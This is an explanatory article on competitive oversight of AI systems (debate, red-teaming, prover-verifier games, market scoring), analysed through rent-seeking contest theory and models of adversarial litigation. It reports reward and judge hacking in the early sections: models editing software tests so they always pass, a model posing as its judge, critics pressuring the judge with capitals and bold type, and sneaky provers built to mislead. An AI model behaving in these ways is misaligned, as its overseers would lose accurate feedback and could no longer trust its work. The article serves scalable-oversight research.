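# When making AI systems compete yields truth, and when it yields wasted effort

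## Schemes that make AI systems compete, and what their effort can do

Competitive oversight means supervising AI systems by rewarding them for beating one another, as decided by a judge, a verifier or a market. Developers use it for work that they cannot easily grade themselves. Much of the recent progress in AI has come on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing programs that must pass tests or doing calculations with known answers. Research plans, summaries of long documents and code that other people must maintain for years have no such check. Even where a check exists, a system can get around it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of systems that learn to edit software tests so that the tests always pass. The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how a supervisor can give accurate feedback to a more capable system.

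A second AI system can help because confirming a fault is often much easier than finding it. A reader may search a long program for hours without success, yet need only a minute to confirm that line 212 fails when the input is empty. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes how a critic that names the line reduces a large problem to a small one the judge can check. Rivalry is meant to motivate the critic's search. If the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer, and the answering system is rewarded when the judge accepts it, the critic has reason to look for faults and the answering system has reason to avoid them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate scheme based on this reasoning.

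But the reward goes to whichever system the judge prefers, and a judge who needs help with a question can pick the wrong winner. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that an AI judge looking at a proposed answer scores how plausible it is, not whether it is correct. Competition therefore favours true answers only to the extent that being right is the easiest way to win.

### The four families

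In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model. In one version, each system defends a different answer. In another, a proposer gives an answer and a critic assesses or attacks it, sometimes with a rebuttal from the proposer. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The winner gets a higher reward in training, which makes the behaviour that won more likely in future.

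In red-teaming, an attacker, either a person or a model, writes inputs designed to make a target model misbehave, for instance by revealing private data or explaining how to build a weapon. A human reviewer or an automatic classifier decides whether the attack worked. If it did, a human attacker earns a fee or a bounty, and an AI attacker receives a training reward. The target is rewarded for keeping to its rules under attack. Developers then commonly retrain the target on the attacks that worked.

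Prover-verifier games train the decider along with the competitors. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced the original game, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) split the prover into two roles. A "helpful" prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for solutions that are wrong and convincing. The verifier, a smaller model, scores one solution at a time and learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so the provers compete to convince it but never respond to each other.

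In market-based scoring, competitors make forecasts instead of arguments. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) sets out a rule under which any trader may change a public estimate, such as a 50% chance that a bill will pass. Once the outcome is known, each trader collects the score of their new estimate and pays the score of the one it replaced. Traders therefore make money if they move the estimate towards what actually happens and lose money if they move it away. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models trade in a similar way with real money on live exchanges. When a question will never have a public outcome, designers need another basis for scoring. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes that one model predict what a person will finally think, while a second earns reward by moving the person's view away from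 that prediction. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores each answer by how much it helps another model predict what the other participants answered.

### Rewards, judges and baselines

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, turn a judge's verdict into a reward by asking the judge for eight independent votes on each exchange. The proposer receives the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight bring the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The game is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to one. Subtracting a half from each reward would make the total zero, and the game zero-sum, without changing how either side should play. Some schemes have no fixed total. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*,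 let the critic agree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose. In Hanson's market, a patron funds the payments, and the total depends on how informative the final estimate is compared with the starting one.

Payoffs in a zero-sum game cancel out only among the players, so an overseer outside the game can still gain from it. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. One professional's win is the other's loss, but the amateur learns roughly who is stronger without being able to evaluate a single move. Suppose that debate raises an overseer's correct verdicts from 70 in a hundred to 85. The debaters' total reward stays the same, but the overseer makes fifteen fewer mistakes. That total would also stay the same if correct verdicts fell to 55, so it can't be used to judge whether the contest is worth running.

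Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model on a judge's verdicts. The model produces several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats with new questions. When the judge is itself an AI model, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Unless a separate check supplies the correct answer, the judge's scores are the only information the training uses about which answers are true.

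A model can win the judge's approval by exploiting its errors and biases instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a judge with no opponent present, the model learned to insert commentary in which it posed as the judge. The usual sign of hacking is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy falls. An opponent may expose such tricks, but it can also learn its own. In a plainer account of the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

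A frozen judge stays the same throughout training, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, so its weaknesses remain while the competitors search for them. A trained judge learns too. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic described a debate design in which the judge trains extensively on questions whose answers the experimenters know, and the verifier of Kirchner and colleagues learns in successive rounds from solutions that earlier provers wrote. Training a judge can repair its weaknesses, but it requires known answers, which an overseer lacks on the hardest questions. The overseer has to hope that skill learned on checkable questions carries over to the harder ones.

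Best-of-N approximates a full training run with less compute. The experimenter draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, so a larger N selects more strongly for whatever the judge rewards. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, calculates the effect from a fixed pool of outputs. If the pool holds K outputs and the experimenter draws n of them with replacement, the output ranked k from the bottom is selected with probability (k/K)ⁿ − ((k−1)/K)ⁿ. In a pool of 50, the top-ranked output has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and about 18% with ten. A critic's outputs are ranked in the opposite order, because a critic does better when the proposer's score is lower. Best-of-N can only select behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can develop a trick that works across many questions.

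To find out whether an opponent adds anything, researchers can compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer before the judge and no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate in 2023, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In the early form, the experimenters assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right half the time. In *open* consultancy, the system defends whatever answer it reached itself. If it answers 70% of questions correctly, the same judge is right 70% of the time. Elasky and colleagues use the open form because making the system argue for a wrong answer can weaken the baseline artificially and make debate look better than it is.

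### Informative, cancelling and misleading effort

Competitors spend effort to win. A lawyer's effort is hours and fees, and an AI system's is longer reasoning, more drafts to choose from or more training. Suppose a homeowner and a builder are in court over a sagging roof. Each side's lawyer has already called one engineer and now hires a second.

The new engineers may open up the ceiling and measure the beams. This effort is informative because the measurements support whichever side is right, which makes the judge more likely to decide correctly.

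They may instead repeat what their colleagues said. The judge, who had heard one engineer against one, now hears two against two and is no more likely to be right than before. This is cancelling effort: it only offsets the rival's. Both clients have paid twice for the same chance of winning, yet neither lawyer could safely have stopped at one engineer while the other side had two. (Economists call the share of a prize that the contestants together spend on winning it *rent dissipation*.)

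The new engineers may instead fill the file with calculations the judge cannot follow, until the judge gives up on the measurements and believes whichever witness sounds more sure. The verdict is then less likely to be correct, so the effort was misleading.

Work is classified by its effect on the verdict, so the same work can fall under different headings with different judges. For example, those calculations might well have informed a judge with an engineering degree. Good intentions don't determine the heading either. Arcadia Alignment describes critics that list and then withdraw several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, by which time the judge is suspicious of everything they say.

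The joint-effort test, a term coined for this reference, separates the three kinds of effort by raising both sides' effort together and measuring the change in the judge's accuracy. If accuracy rises, the added effort was informative on balance. If it stays flat, the efforts cancelled, and if it falls, they misled. Raising only one side's effort can't separate the three kinds, because in almost any contest extra work helps the correct verdict when the side that is right does it and hurts when the side that is wrong does it. The result can also change with the amount of effort. For example, if a judge is right 70% of the time when each side submits its only draft, 80% when each submits the best of ten, and 75% when each submits the best of a hundred, the added effort informs at first and misleads later. Flat accuracy is harder to interpret, because a judge who is already right 99% of the time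 has almost no room to improve, and because useful and harmful effort may be present in equal amounts.

Existing experiments come close to this test. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tracks the judge's accuracy as debaters become more skilled by training against copies of themselves. Arcadia Alignment varies best-of-N for the proposer and the critic separately and then raises both together, but it measures the accuracy of the proposer's selected answers rather than the judge's verdicts.

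### Better verdicts, better answers and the bill

The judge's accuracy is how often its verdict on an answer is right. Answer accuracy is how often the competing system's own answers are right. The two need not move together. For example, a harsh critic might lead the judge to accept only 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the proposer's answers are correct, the judge's verdict is then right 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Yet a correct answer still earns, on average, six times the reward of a wrong one, so training on those rewards pushes the proposer towards correct answers. Kenton and colleagues observed a milder case. When they instructed both proposer and critic to mislead a deliberately weakened judge, the verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much.

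Which figure matters depends on how the scheme is used. Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer, so they can tolerate a lying critic as long as the proposer ends up correct. Someone who runs a debate to decide whether to accept an answer needs the verdict to be correct.

Competition can take more money and computing power without improving either kind of accuracy. For one best-of-N experiment with a critique and a rebuttal, Arcadia Alignment made about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question, which cost roughly $500, plus about $3 for the judge. A working system would need far fewer calls than this research measurement did. Kenton and colleagues found that debate took more training steps than the single-player baseline to reach its best accuracy, partly because only half of each batch taught the proposer to solve problems.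 A single system could use the same computing power to think for longer, so a fair comparison must let it do so. Arcadia Alignment ran such a control, giving proposers working alone a reasoning budget as long as the longest debate transcript.

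## How competing for a fixed prize uses up effort

Competitors can put a great deal of effort into a contest without making the verdict any more accurate. Economists came to understand this kind of waste by studying monopoly. A monopolist charges more and sells less, and in the 1950s economists counted only the lost sales as a cost to society. They treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid as a transfer from them to the firm. On this accounting, monopoly looked almost harmless. Gordon Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, lists two estimates of the loss, 0.07% and 0.01% of national output.

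*The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock, 1967) argues that firms spend money to obtain a transfer of wealth. Suppose a firm would earn $100 as a monopolist and can force out its rivals by investing $99. It makes the investment but gains only $1, because $99 of resources went into winning the monopoly. Lobbying for a tariff uses up resources in the same way, and so does theft. Stolen goods still exist after the burglary, but the labour that went into stealing and guarding them could have made something else.

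Anne Krueger arrived at the same idea in 1974 and named it rent-seeking. A *rent* here is income from a privilege, such as a licence to import cheap foreign goods and sell them at the high domestic price. According to the website Econlib, Krueger estimated that regulation created rents worth 7.3% of India's national income in 1964. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, assumed that firms pursue a monopoly until the expected profit from doing so is zero, so together they spend the full value of the prize. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison summarise this early work in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* by saying that it costs a dollar to capture a dollar. In 1980 Tullock published a model for calculating the share of the prize that competitors spend, instead of assuming it.

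### The Tullock contest

Two competitors want a prize worth V. The first makes effort x and the second makes effort y. Each unit of effort costs 1, and the loser gets nothing back. The first competitor wins with probability

P = xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ).

In a contest success function with exponent r, each side's chance of winning is its effort raised to the power r, divided by the sum of both sides' efforts raised to that power. The exponent is called the contest's decisiveness. With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle, so someone who buys three tickets against a rival's one wins 75% of the time. With r = 2, the same three-to-one lead wins 90% of the time, and with r = 0, effort makes no difference. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call a contest with a low exponent noisy. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the side that puts in more effort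 always wins and neither side gets its effort back.

The first competitor's expected profit is VP − x. Differentiating P shows that one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by (r/x)P(1 − P). The competitor stops adding effort when the extra unit brings in exactly what it costs:

V × (r/x) × P(1 − P) = 1, so x = rVP(1 − P).

The same calculation for y gives the same result, so the efforts are equal and P is one half. Each side spends rV/4, and together they spend rV/2. For a prize of 100 with r = 1, each side spends 25, for a total of 50, and expects a profit of 25.

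Both would be better off spending 1 each, since each would still win half the time and expect a profit of 49. But if one side spends 1, the other does best by spending 9, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and an expected profit of 81. Holding back therefore hurts either side unless something also restrains its rival.

With n identical competitors, each wins with probability 1/n. Putting that into the same condition gives an effort of rV(n − 1)/n² each, so the share of the prize that they spend together, the rent dissipation, is

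r(n − 1)/n.

With r = 1, two competitors use up 50% of the prize, five use up 80% and a hundred use up 99%. Posner's assumption therefore holds in the limit, as the number of entrants in the raffle grows. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) obtains the same rate of waste from a raffle in which each additional unit of effort takes more resources than the last. If doubling one's effort takes four times the resources, the result is the same as setting r to one half, and even an unlimited number of competitors would waste no more than half the prize.

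The formula holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two competitors and 1.25 for five. When r equals that limit, each competitor's expected profit is zero. Above it, the formula would have them together spend more than the prize is worth, and any one of them would do better by staying out. No single level of effort is then stable for all of them, so in equilibrium they choose their effort at random. In the all-pay auction, their total spending averages the full value of the prize, as Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) note in *From Monopoly to Competition*. This full dissipation is ideal for the designers they study, such as employers, who want contestants to work as hard as possible, but an overseer who wants correct verdicts doesn't have that reason to welcome it.

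Fiercer competition can reduce total spending on a prize. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), where each side's best reply to the other follows a cubic curve, total spending peaks at an intermediate level of competitive pressure. Beyond the peak, the competitors begin to randomise and spend less on average. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) compares rules for awarding a prize through a series of battles. In a best-of series or a tug-of-war, where the winner must build up a large enough lead, total effort stays below the value of the prize however long the contest is, because a competitor who falls behind becomes discouraged and cuts back. When the prize goes to whoever wins a given number of battles in a row, a single loss wipes out the leader's progress, so a long contest can use up almost the whole prize.

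People in laboratory contests tend to put in more effort than these equilibria predict. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) reports an experiment in which fixed pairs competed for 20 periods. The excess effort was largest in the first five periods. Many players also kept competing when an opponent's very high effort should have led them to give up. The equilibrium figures are therefore a benchmark rather than a forecast, and effort may exceed them in early rounds.

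### Giving truth an advantage

So far nothing distinguishes a competitor who is right from one who is wrong. Let x now be the effort of the side defending the correct answer and y the effort of the side defending a wrong one. The correct side wins with probability

P = θxʳ / (θxʳ + yʳ).

The truth advantage, θ, gives the odds that truth wins when both sides make equal effort. If θ is 1, the judge can't tell a true case from an equally well-prepared false one. If θ is 3, truth wins three times for every loss, or 75% of the time. The odds in general are

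P/(1 − P) = θ × (x/y)ʳ.

If both competitors double their effort, x/y stays the same, and so do the odds of winning. The model is defined so that the odds depend only on this ratio, so all effort in it is cancelling effort under the joint-effort test.

An extra unit of effort still changes P, the correct side's chance of winning, by (r/x)P(1 − P), because θ affects P but not the form of the derivative. Each side therefore again spends rVP(1 − P). This amount is largest when P is one half, which at equal costs happens when θ is 1 and truth has no advantage. Both sides spend less in a lopsided contest because extra effort brings a smaller return.

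With V = 100, r = 1 and θ = 3, truth wins 75% of the time and each side spends 100 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75 units of effort, for a total of 37.5. The side defending the wrong answer still has reason to compete, because it expects to win 25 and spend 18.75. (If r were above 4/3, it would spend more than it expected to win at these efforts, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.) The amount of effort spent has no effect on accuracy. If a rule limited each side to one unit, truth would still win 75% of the time and the total effort would be 2.

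These results change when a unit of effort costs one side more than the other. The two sides still spend equal amounts of money, but the side with the lower cost gets more effort for it. If each unit costs the lying side 2 instead of 1, perhaps because invented evidence takes work to keep consistent, the truthful side puts in twice as much effort as the lying side. This raises the odds in truth's favor from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, so truth wins 86% of the time, and total spending falls to about 24.5. If refuting a falsehood instead costs twice as much per unit as asserting it, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, truth wins only 60% of the time, and total spending rises to 48. Debate researchers worry about an extreme version, the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

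| V = 100, r = 1 | Truth wins | Total spending | Truth wins if each side may use only one unit | Total spending under that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, equal costs | 50% | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| θ = 3, equal costs | 75% | 37.5 | 75% | 2 |
| θ = 3, lying costs twice as much | 86% | 24.5 | 75% | 3 |
| θ = 3, refuting costs twice as much | 60% | 48 | 75% | 3 |

An equal limit on effort removes the advantage of the side that can argue at lower cost. In this model the limit always saves money, but it helps the truth win only when lying costs less than honesty, and makes the truth less likely to win when lying costs more.

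Unequal stakes give one side an advantage in the same way. If both sides face equal costs but winning is worth twice as much to one, that side makes twice the effort. Hovenkamp and Salop study antitrust lawsuits in which a smaller firm accuses a dominant one of shutting it out of the market. The dominant firm usually has more money at stake, so it invests more in the case, and the accuser wins less often than would be efficient. A constant-sum debate avoids this problem within each exchange because both debaters have the same amount at stake.

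### Decisiveness in a lawsuit

In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) modeled a lawsuit whose outcome depends on the defendant's true degree of fault and each side's effort. They solved the model both for litigants who choose their efforts simultaneously and for litigants who move in turn. They judged the outcomes by justice, meaning that the plaintiff's relative success should match the defendant's fault, and by low total cost. How well the outcomes met these standards depended on how decisive effort was relative to true fault.

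Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write the earlier paper's formula as

P = Fxʳ / (Fxʳ + (1 − F)yʳ),

where F is the degree of fault, between 0 and 1, and x is the plaintiff's effort. For a plaintiff in the right this is the truth-weighted contest with θ = F/(1 − F), so a fault of 0.75 corresponds to a truth advantage of 3. If both sides face the same costs and stakes and choose simultaneously, their efforts are equal and P equals F. Justice is then perfect for any r that allows this equilibrium, and a higher r only makes the lawsuit more expensive.

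Decisiveness affects how often truth wins once the two sides' costs differ. Suppose again that θ is 3, and that effort costs the truthful side twice as much. Lowering r from 1 to 0.5 raises truth's chance of winning from 60% to 68% and cuts total spending from 48 to about 22. Both results improve because the liar's cost advantage has less effect on the verdict when the judge is less responsive to effort. The same change would make truth win less often if the truthful side had the lower cost. It would also do so if a judge could ignore effort only by ignoring evidence, but the formula excludes that possibility by keeping θ separate from r.

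Osório and Luppi object that unlimited effort can make victory nearly certain under this formula, whereas a weak court case may stay weak however much the litigant spends. In their alternative, part of each side's argument is unsound and the opponent can exploit it. If 80% of the plaintiff's argument is sound and 60% of the defendant's is, the plaintiff's chance of winning always lies between 40% and 80%. These limits also reduce the incentive to spend. When both arguments are two-thirds sound and each side pays its own costs, their formula implies total spending of one sixth of the prize, compared with half in the ordinary contest. If the loser must pay both sides' costs, total spending rises back to half the prize, because the winner also avoids the bill.

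### A judge who takes evidence at face value

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive the contest formula from the way an audience might update its beliefs. In their model, a court starts with some probability that the defendant is guilty. The plaintiff presents evidence of strength e₁ and the defendant evidence of strength e₂. The court multiplies its starting odds of guilt by (e₁/e₂)ʳ, so when r is 1, the odds double if the plaintiff's evidence is twice as strong as the defendant's. Skaperdas and Vaidya base this rule partly on experiments in which people's sense of brightness, loudness and the strength of opinions followed a power law.

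The strength of each side's evidence depends on how much it spends and whether it is right. By assumption, the side that is right usually produces stronger evidence when both spend the same amount. Substituting this evidence into the formula for the court's updated belief gives the weighted contest formula. If the court finds for each side with a probability equal to its belief that the side is right, the weighted contest formula also gives each side's chance of winning.

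In the derivation, the truth advantage θ depends on the court's starting beliefs as well as the strength of the evidence. Suppose the defendant is guilty, r is 1, and equal spending gives the plaintiff evidence three times as strong. If the court starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, θ is 3. If it starts out thinking guilt only 25% likely, its odds of one to three cancel the plaintiff's stronger evidence and θ is 1. An audience's prejudice can therefore remove truth's advantage even when true evidence is easier to produce. The evidence itself can also favour the wrong side. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention people made ill by asbestos, who may struggle to prove what caused their illness, so θ could be below 1 in such a case.

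The court in this model weighs the evidence without knowing how much each side spent or how spending turns into evidence, so a rich litigant with a false claim can mislead it. A judge who knew that the defendant had consulted fifty experts and brought the only favourable one would give that expert's opinion less weight. Skaperdas and Vaidya defend their assumption as realistic for juries and other audiences that react mainly to the evidence presented to them. The assumption may also fit an AI judge that is given a transcript but no information about the discarded drafts.

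The rule for reaching a verdict also affects decisiveness. If the court convicts whenever its belief passes a fixed threshold, and both sides know its starting belief, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which slightly stronger evidence can turn certain defeat into certain victory. If the litigants are unsure of the starting belief, the outcome again changes gradually with the evidence. By the same reasoning, a debate would be highly decisive if the AI judge's eight votes always agreed, especially after long training had taught the debaters its leanings, and less decisive if the votes split according to the judge's confidence.

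### When spending makes the judge better informed

Informative effort, such as measuring the beams of the sagging roof, raises θ, so a fixed θ rules out the most hopeful reason for holding a contest.

In Skaperdas and Vaidya's second model, more effort can inform the judge at first and later undo the gain. Money buys a chance of finding a piece of evidence, rather than evidence of a known strength. In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning is one half plus a constant times the difference between its chance of finding something and the other side's. If the constant is 0.4, and a modest search gives the truthful side a 20% chance of finding evidence and the other side a 10% chance, the truthful side wins 54% of the time. If both search twice as hard and their chances double to 40% and 20%, the truthful side wins 58% of the time. But if both search so thoroughly that each is certain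 to find something the court believes, the truthful side loses its advantage and wins only 50% of the time.

The worked example can include the same effect. With V = 100 and r = 1, suppose that θ is 1 when neither side has made any effort, because the judge has heard only two bare assertions. Suppose also that θ rises linearly with total effort and reaches 3 when the total is 37.5. If each side treats θ as given when choosing its effort, total effort settles at 37.5. This effort raises the probability that truth wins from 50% to 75%.

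Total effort and accuracy are the same as when θ was fixed at 3, so we can't tell which model is right by observing one contest at its usual level of effort, but we can by changing both sides' effort. If each side could use only one unit, truth would still win 75% of the time with a fixed θ, but only about 53% of the time if θ depends on effort. Such a limit would therefore save nearly all the effort without reducing accuracy if θ is fixed, but would remove nearly all the benefit of the contest if θ depends on effort.

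Real competitors might notice that they influence θ. The truthful side would then have another reason to spend, and the other side would have a reason to hold back or to spend on confusing the judge instead. High spending doesn't show that the judge is learning anything. If joint spending lowered θ from 3 to 1, for example, accuracy would fall to 50% even though total spending would be 50, the highest in the table.

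### Searching for the best argument

AI debaters often put in more effort by writing several drafts and submitting the best. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses this kind of competition. Each of N players draws values at random from the same distribution and pays c per draw. A player may stop at any time and submit a value, without seeing what the others have drawn. The highest submitted value wins a prize W.

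In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone accepts the first draw above a common threshold. The chance that any one draw passes it is

Nc/W.

When two players compete for a prize of 100 and each draw costs 1, each player keeps drawing until they get a result in the top 2%. This takes 50 draws on average, so each player expects to spend 50 and together they expect to spend 100, the whole prize. With five players, each stops at a result in the top 5%, which takes 20 draws on average, so the expected total is again 100. In general, with N players, a prize W and a cost c per draw, each player makes W/(Nc) draws on average and spends W/N, so together they spend W.

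The distribution of values does not affect this total. Whether most draws are nearly identical or a few are far better than the rest, players raise their thresholds until their expected profit is zero. A player who stopped with a draw exactly at the threshold would win nothing, because every opponent submits something higher. Stopping and continuing are equally attractive at the threshold, so continuing must also be worth nothing, which means that the expected cost of further search equals the expected winnings.

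If the number of draws is limited, players can't search enough to compete away all the profit. For example, if two players get ten draws each and each draw costs 1, they can spend at most 20 in total competing for the prize of 100. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also consider a planner who values the quality of the winning draw. With unlimited search, the planner does best with two players, each searching selectively. With limited search, more players can be better if the distribution occasionally produces exceptional values.

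The application to debate is this report's inference, not a result from *Search Contests*. Each draft of an argument corresponds to a draw in the contest, and its persuasiveness to the judge corresponds to the value of that draw. If every draft uses resources, debaters can write as many drafts as they like, and true and false arguments have the same distribution of persuasiveness, then two debaters will use up resources worth the whole reward. Truth will win half the time, as it would if each debater had submitted its first draft.

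When the distributions differ, the symmetric result no longer applies, and accuracy depends on each side's best drafts rather than its typical ones. Suppose draft scores are normally distributed, with honest drafts averaging 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and dishonest drafts averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If each side submits a single draft, the honest one scores higher about 67% of the time. If each submits the best of a hundred, the honest side's best averages about 3.5 and the dishonest side's about 5.0, so the dishonest side usually wins because its drafts vary more. Honest drafts could just as well be the more varied ones, in which case writing more drafts would help the honest side.

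*On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998) describes a related bias in a model where two opposed parties search for evidence one piece at a time. Although the court treats their submissions even-handedly, the verdict can still favour one side if that side can search more cheaply or draws from a better distribution of evidence.

### What stands in for cost when the competitors are AI systems

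A firm that loses a lobbying contest has less money afterwards, but a language model loses no reward by putting more effort into its arguments unless the designers subtract a penalty for length or computing power. Without that penalty, it has no incentive to stop when extra effort adds little, so it uses the budget it has. In a best-of-N experiment, for instance, the experimenter fixes the number of drafts in advance, so N is an imposed limit and not an equilibrium choice. The formulas for equilibrium effort apply only where a designer has penalized effort. The formula for the chance of winning doesn't depend on a penalty, so it can still describe how a given amount of effort on each side affects the verdict.

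The debaters use up several kinds of resources that belong to other people. The operator pays for the compute behind every draft and every hidden line of reasoning. Training steps are also limited, and a step used to teach a debater to counter its rival's latest rhetorical habit can't be used to teach it to solve problems. The judge's attention is scarcer still. A long argument takes up attention that the judge could have given to the decisive point, and neither debater bears that loss. Compute, training steps and attention have no common unit, so a figure such as "37.5% of the prize" has no direct equivalent in a training run.

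Training also doesn't guarantee that AI competitors reach an equilibrium. One may improve faster than the other, or both may keep cycling through tactics. The model also reduces effort to a single number, so it can represent the difference between a thousand words of careful checking and a thousand words of distraction only as a change in θ.

Researchers can estimate θ and r without assigning a value to effort. If truth wins 75% of debates when each side submits the best of ten drafts, θ is 3 at that level of effort. If giving only the truthful side twenty drafts raises its wins to 80%, its odds have risen from 3 to 4, which makes r about 0.4. Researchers can then complete the joint-effort test by giving both sides twenty drafts. If the extra drafts only cancel out, the odds return to 3. Data from real lawsuits are harder to interpret because litigants consider the strength of their case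 when choosing how much to spend. Jia and colleagues discuss this problem, called endogeneity, in their survey. Researchers can avoid it in an AI experiment by setting both sides' effort directly.

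## When opposed advocates bring out the truth: economic theory and courtroom experiments

The contest formula takes the truth advantage as given. Economists have tried to explain where such an advantage might come from by modelling what opposed parties know, what they can prove and how a judge interprets what they show. Several of these models support the old legal idea that rivalry brings out the truth, but each relies on assumptions that a real contest may not meet.

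### Evidence that a party can hide but not forge

Suppose a seller has a machine whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the quality and holds an inspector's certificate that proves it. The seller can show or withhold the certificate, but can't alter it. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every seller withheld the certificate, the buyer would expect a quality of 3. Sellers of 4s and 5s would do better by showing theirs. Once they do, a missing certificate means a quality of 1, 2 or 3, so the buyer expects 2, and sellers of 3s start showing theirs too. A missing certificate then means 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, so sellers of 2s show theirs. Only sellers of 1s still withhold the certificate, so the buyer can infer their quality. Economists call this process unravelling. It reveals the quality in every case, even though the seller has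 no rival and wants only a high price.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties, commonly believed to bring out all the relevant facts, may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically and is well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences. The buyer in the example has to know that a certificate exists and that the seller wants a high price. If only half of all sellers had certificates and the buyer couldn't tell which, sellers whose certificates showed a 1 or a 2 could withhold them and pass as sellers who had none. The buyer would then pay about 2.6 for any machine offered without a certificate.

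A naive buyer, who infers nothing from a missing certificate, keeps paying 3 and overpays for every 1 and 2. An opponent who holds the same certificate as the seller but wants a low price can protect this buyer. The opponent reveals the 1s and 2s, and the seller reveals the 4s and 5s. Neither gains by revealing a 3, but the buyer already guesses 3 when no certificate is shown. The buyer therefore pays the correct price every time without thinking about anyone's motives.

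Rivalry works here because, whatever the truth is, someone who can prove it wants the buyer to believe it. Having more than one source isn't enough, because two dealers who both wanted a high price would both hide the 1s and 2s. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that where interests are less opposed, the decision maker needs scepticism as well as competition.

Costs can also keep parties from revealing evidence. If showing the certificate cost 1.5, the seller of a 4 wouldn't pay that to raise the price from 3 to 4. Emons and Fluet (2016) found that when reporting is costly, opposed parties typically don't reveal everything, and that a decision maker can sometimes do better by barring one of them from reporting. If parties can falsify their evidence at a cost, they may exaggerate in opposite directions. An arbiter who understands this can't take either report at face value, but can average the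 two.

### Why two partisans can cost less than one investigator

The seller's certificate already existed, but usually someone has to search for evidence, and their employer can't easily tell how hard they searched. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that hiring two partisans can then be better than hiring one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend the model.

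A decision maker must choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. Evidence may exist for A, B, both or neither. If only the evidence for A turns up, A is the best choice, and if only the evidence for B turns up, B is. If both or neither turn up, the status quo is best. A court couldn't verify effort or evidence, so the employer can't write a contract that depends on them and can base pay only on the decision.

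Suppose that searching for one side's evidence costs 10 and succeeds 40% of the time. An employer who hires one investigator for both searches has to offer a reward for a decision to change the status quo, since the investigator could earn a reward for keeping it without searching at all. But finding evidence for both sides leaves the status quo in place, just as finding none does. One search leads to a change 40% of the time, and two searches lead to a change 48% of the time. Because the second search adds only eight percentage points, the reward must be at least 125 to cover that search's cost. The investigator then expects to earn 60 for work that costs 20. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward would be large enough.

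Now suppose the employer hires one advocate for A and another for B, and pays each only if their policy wins. When both search, A wins 24% of the time, because its advocate must succeed (40%) and the opponent must fail (60%). A reward of about 41.7 therefore covers the cost of the search. For the same evidence, the employer expects to pay the two advocates 20 in total, a third of what the investigator would earn.

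The saving comes from giving each person a task in which success never cancels their own reward, so it doesn't depend on advocates being more diligent or honest than investigators. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the decision maker can commit in advance to payments based on the outcome, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) note in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. In the version that Beniers and colleagues use, the agents also can't forge or conceal what they find. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that pay for the information itself, and still finds partisans cheaper than impartial agents.

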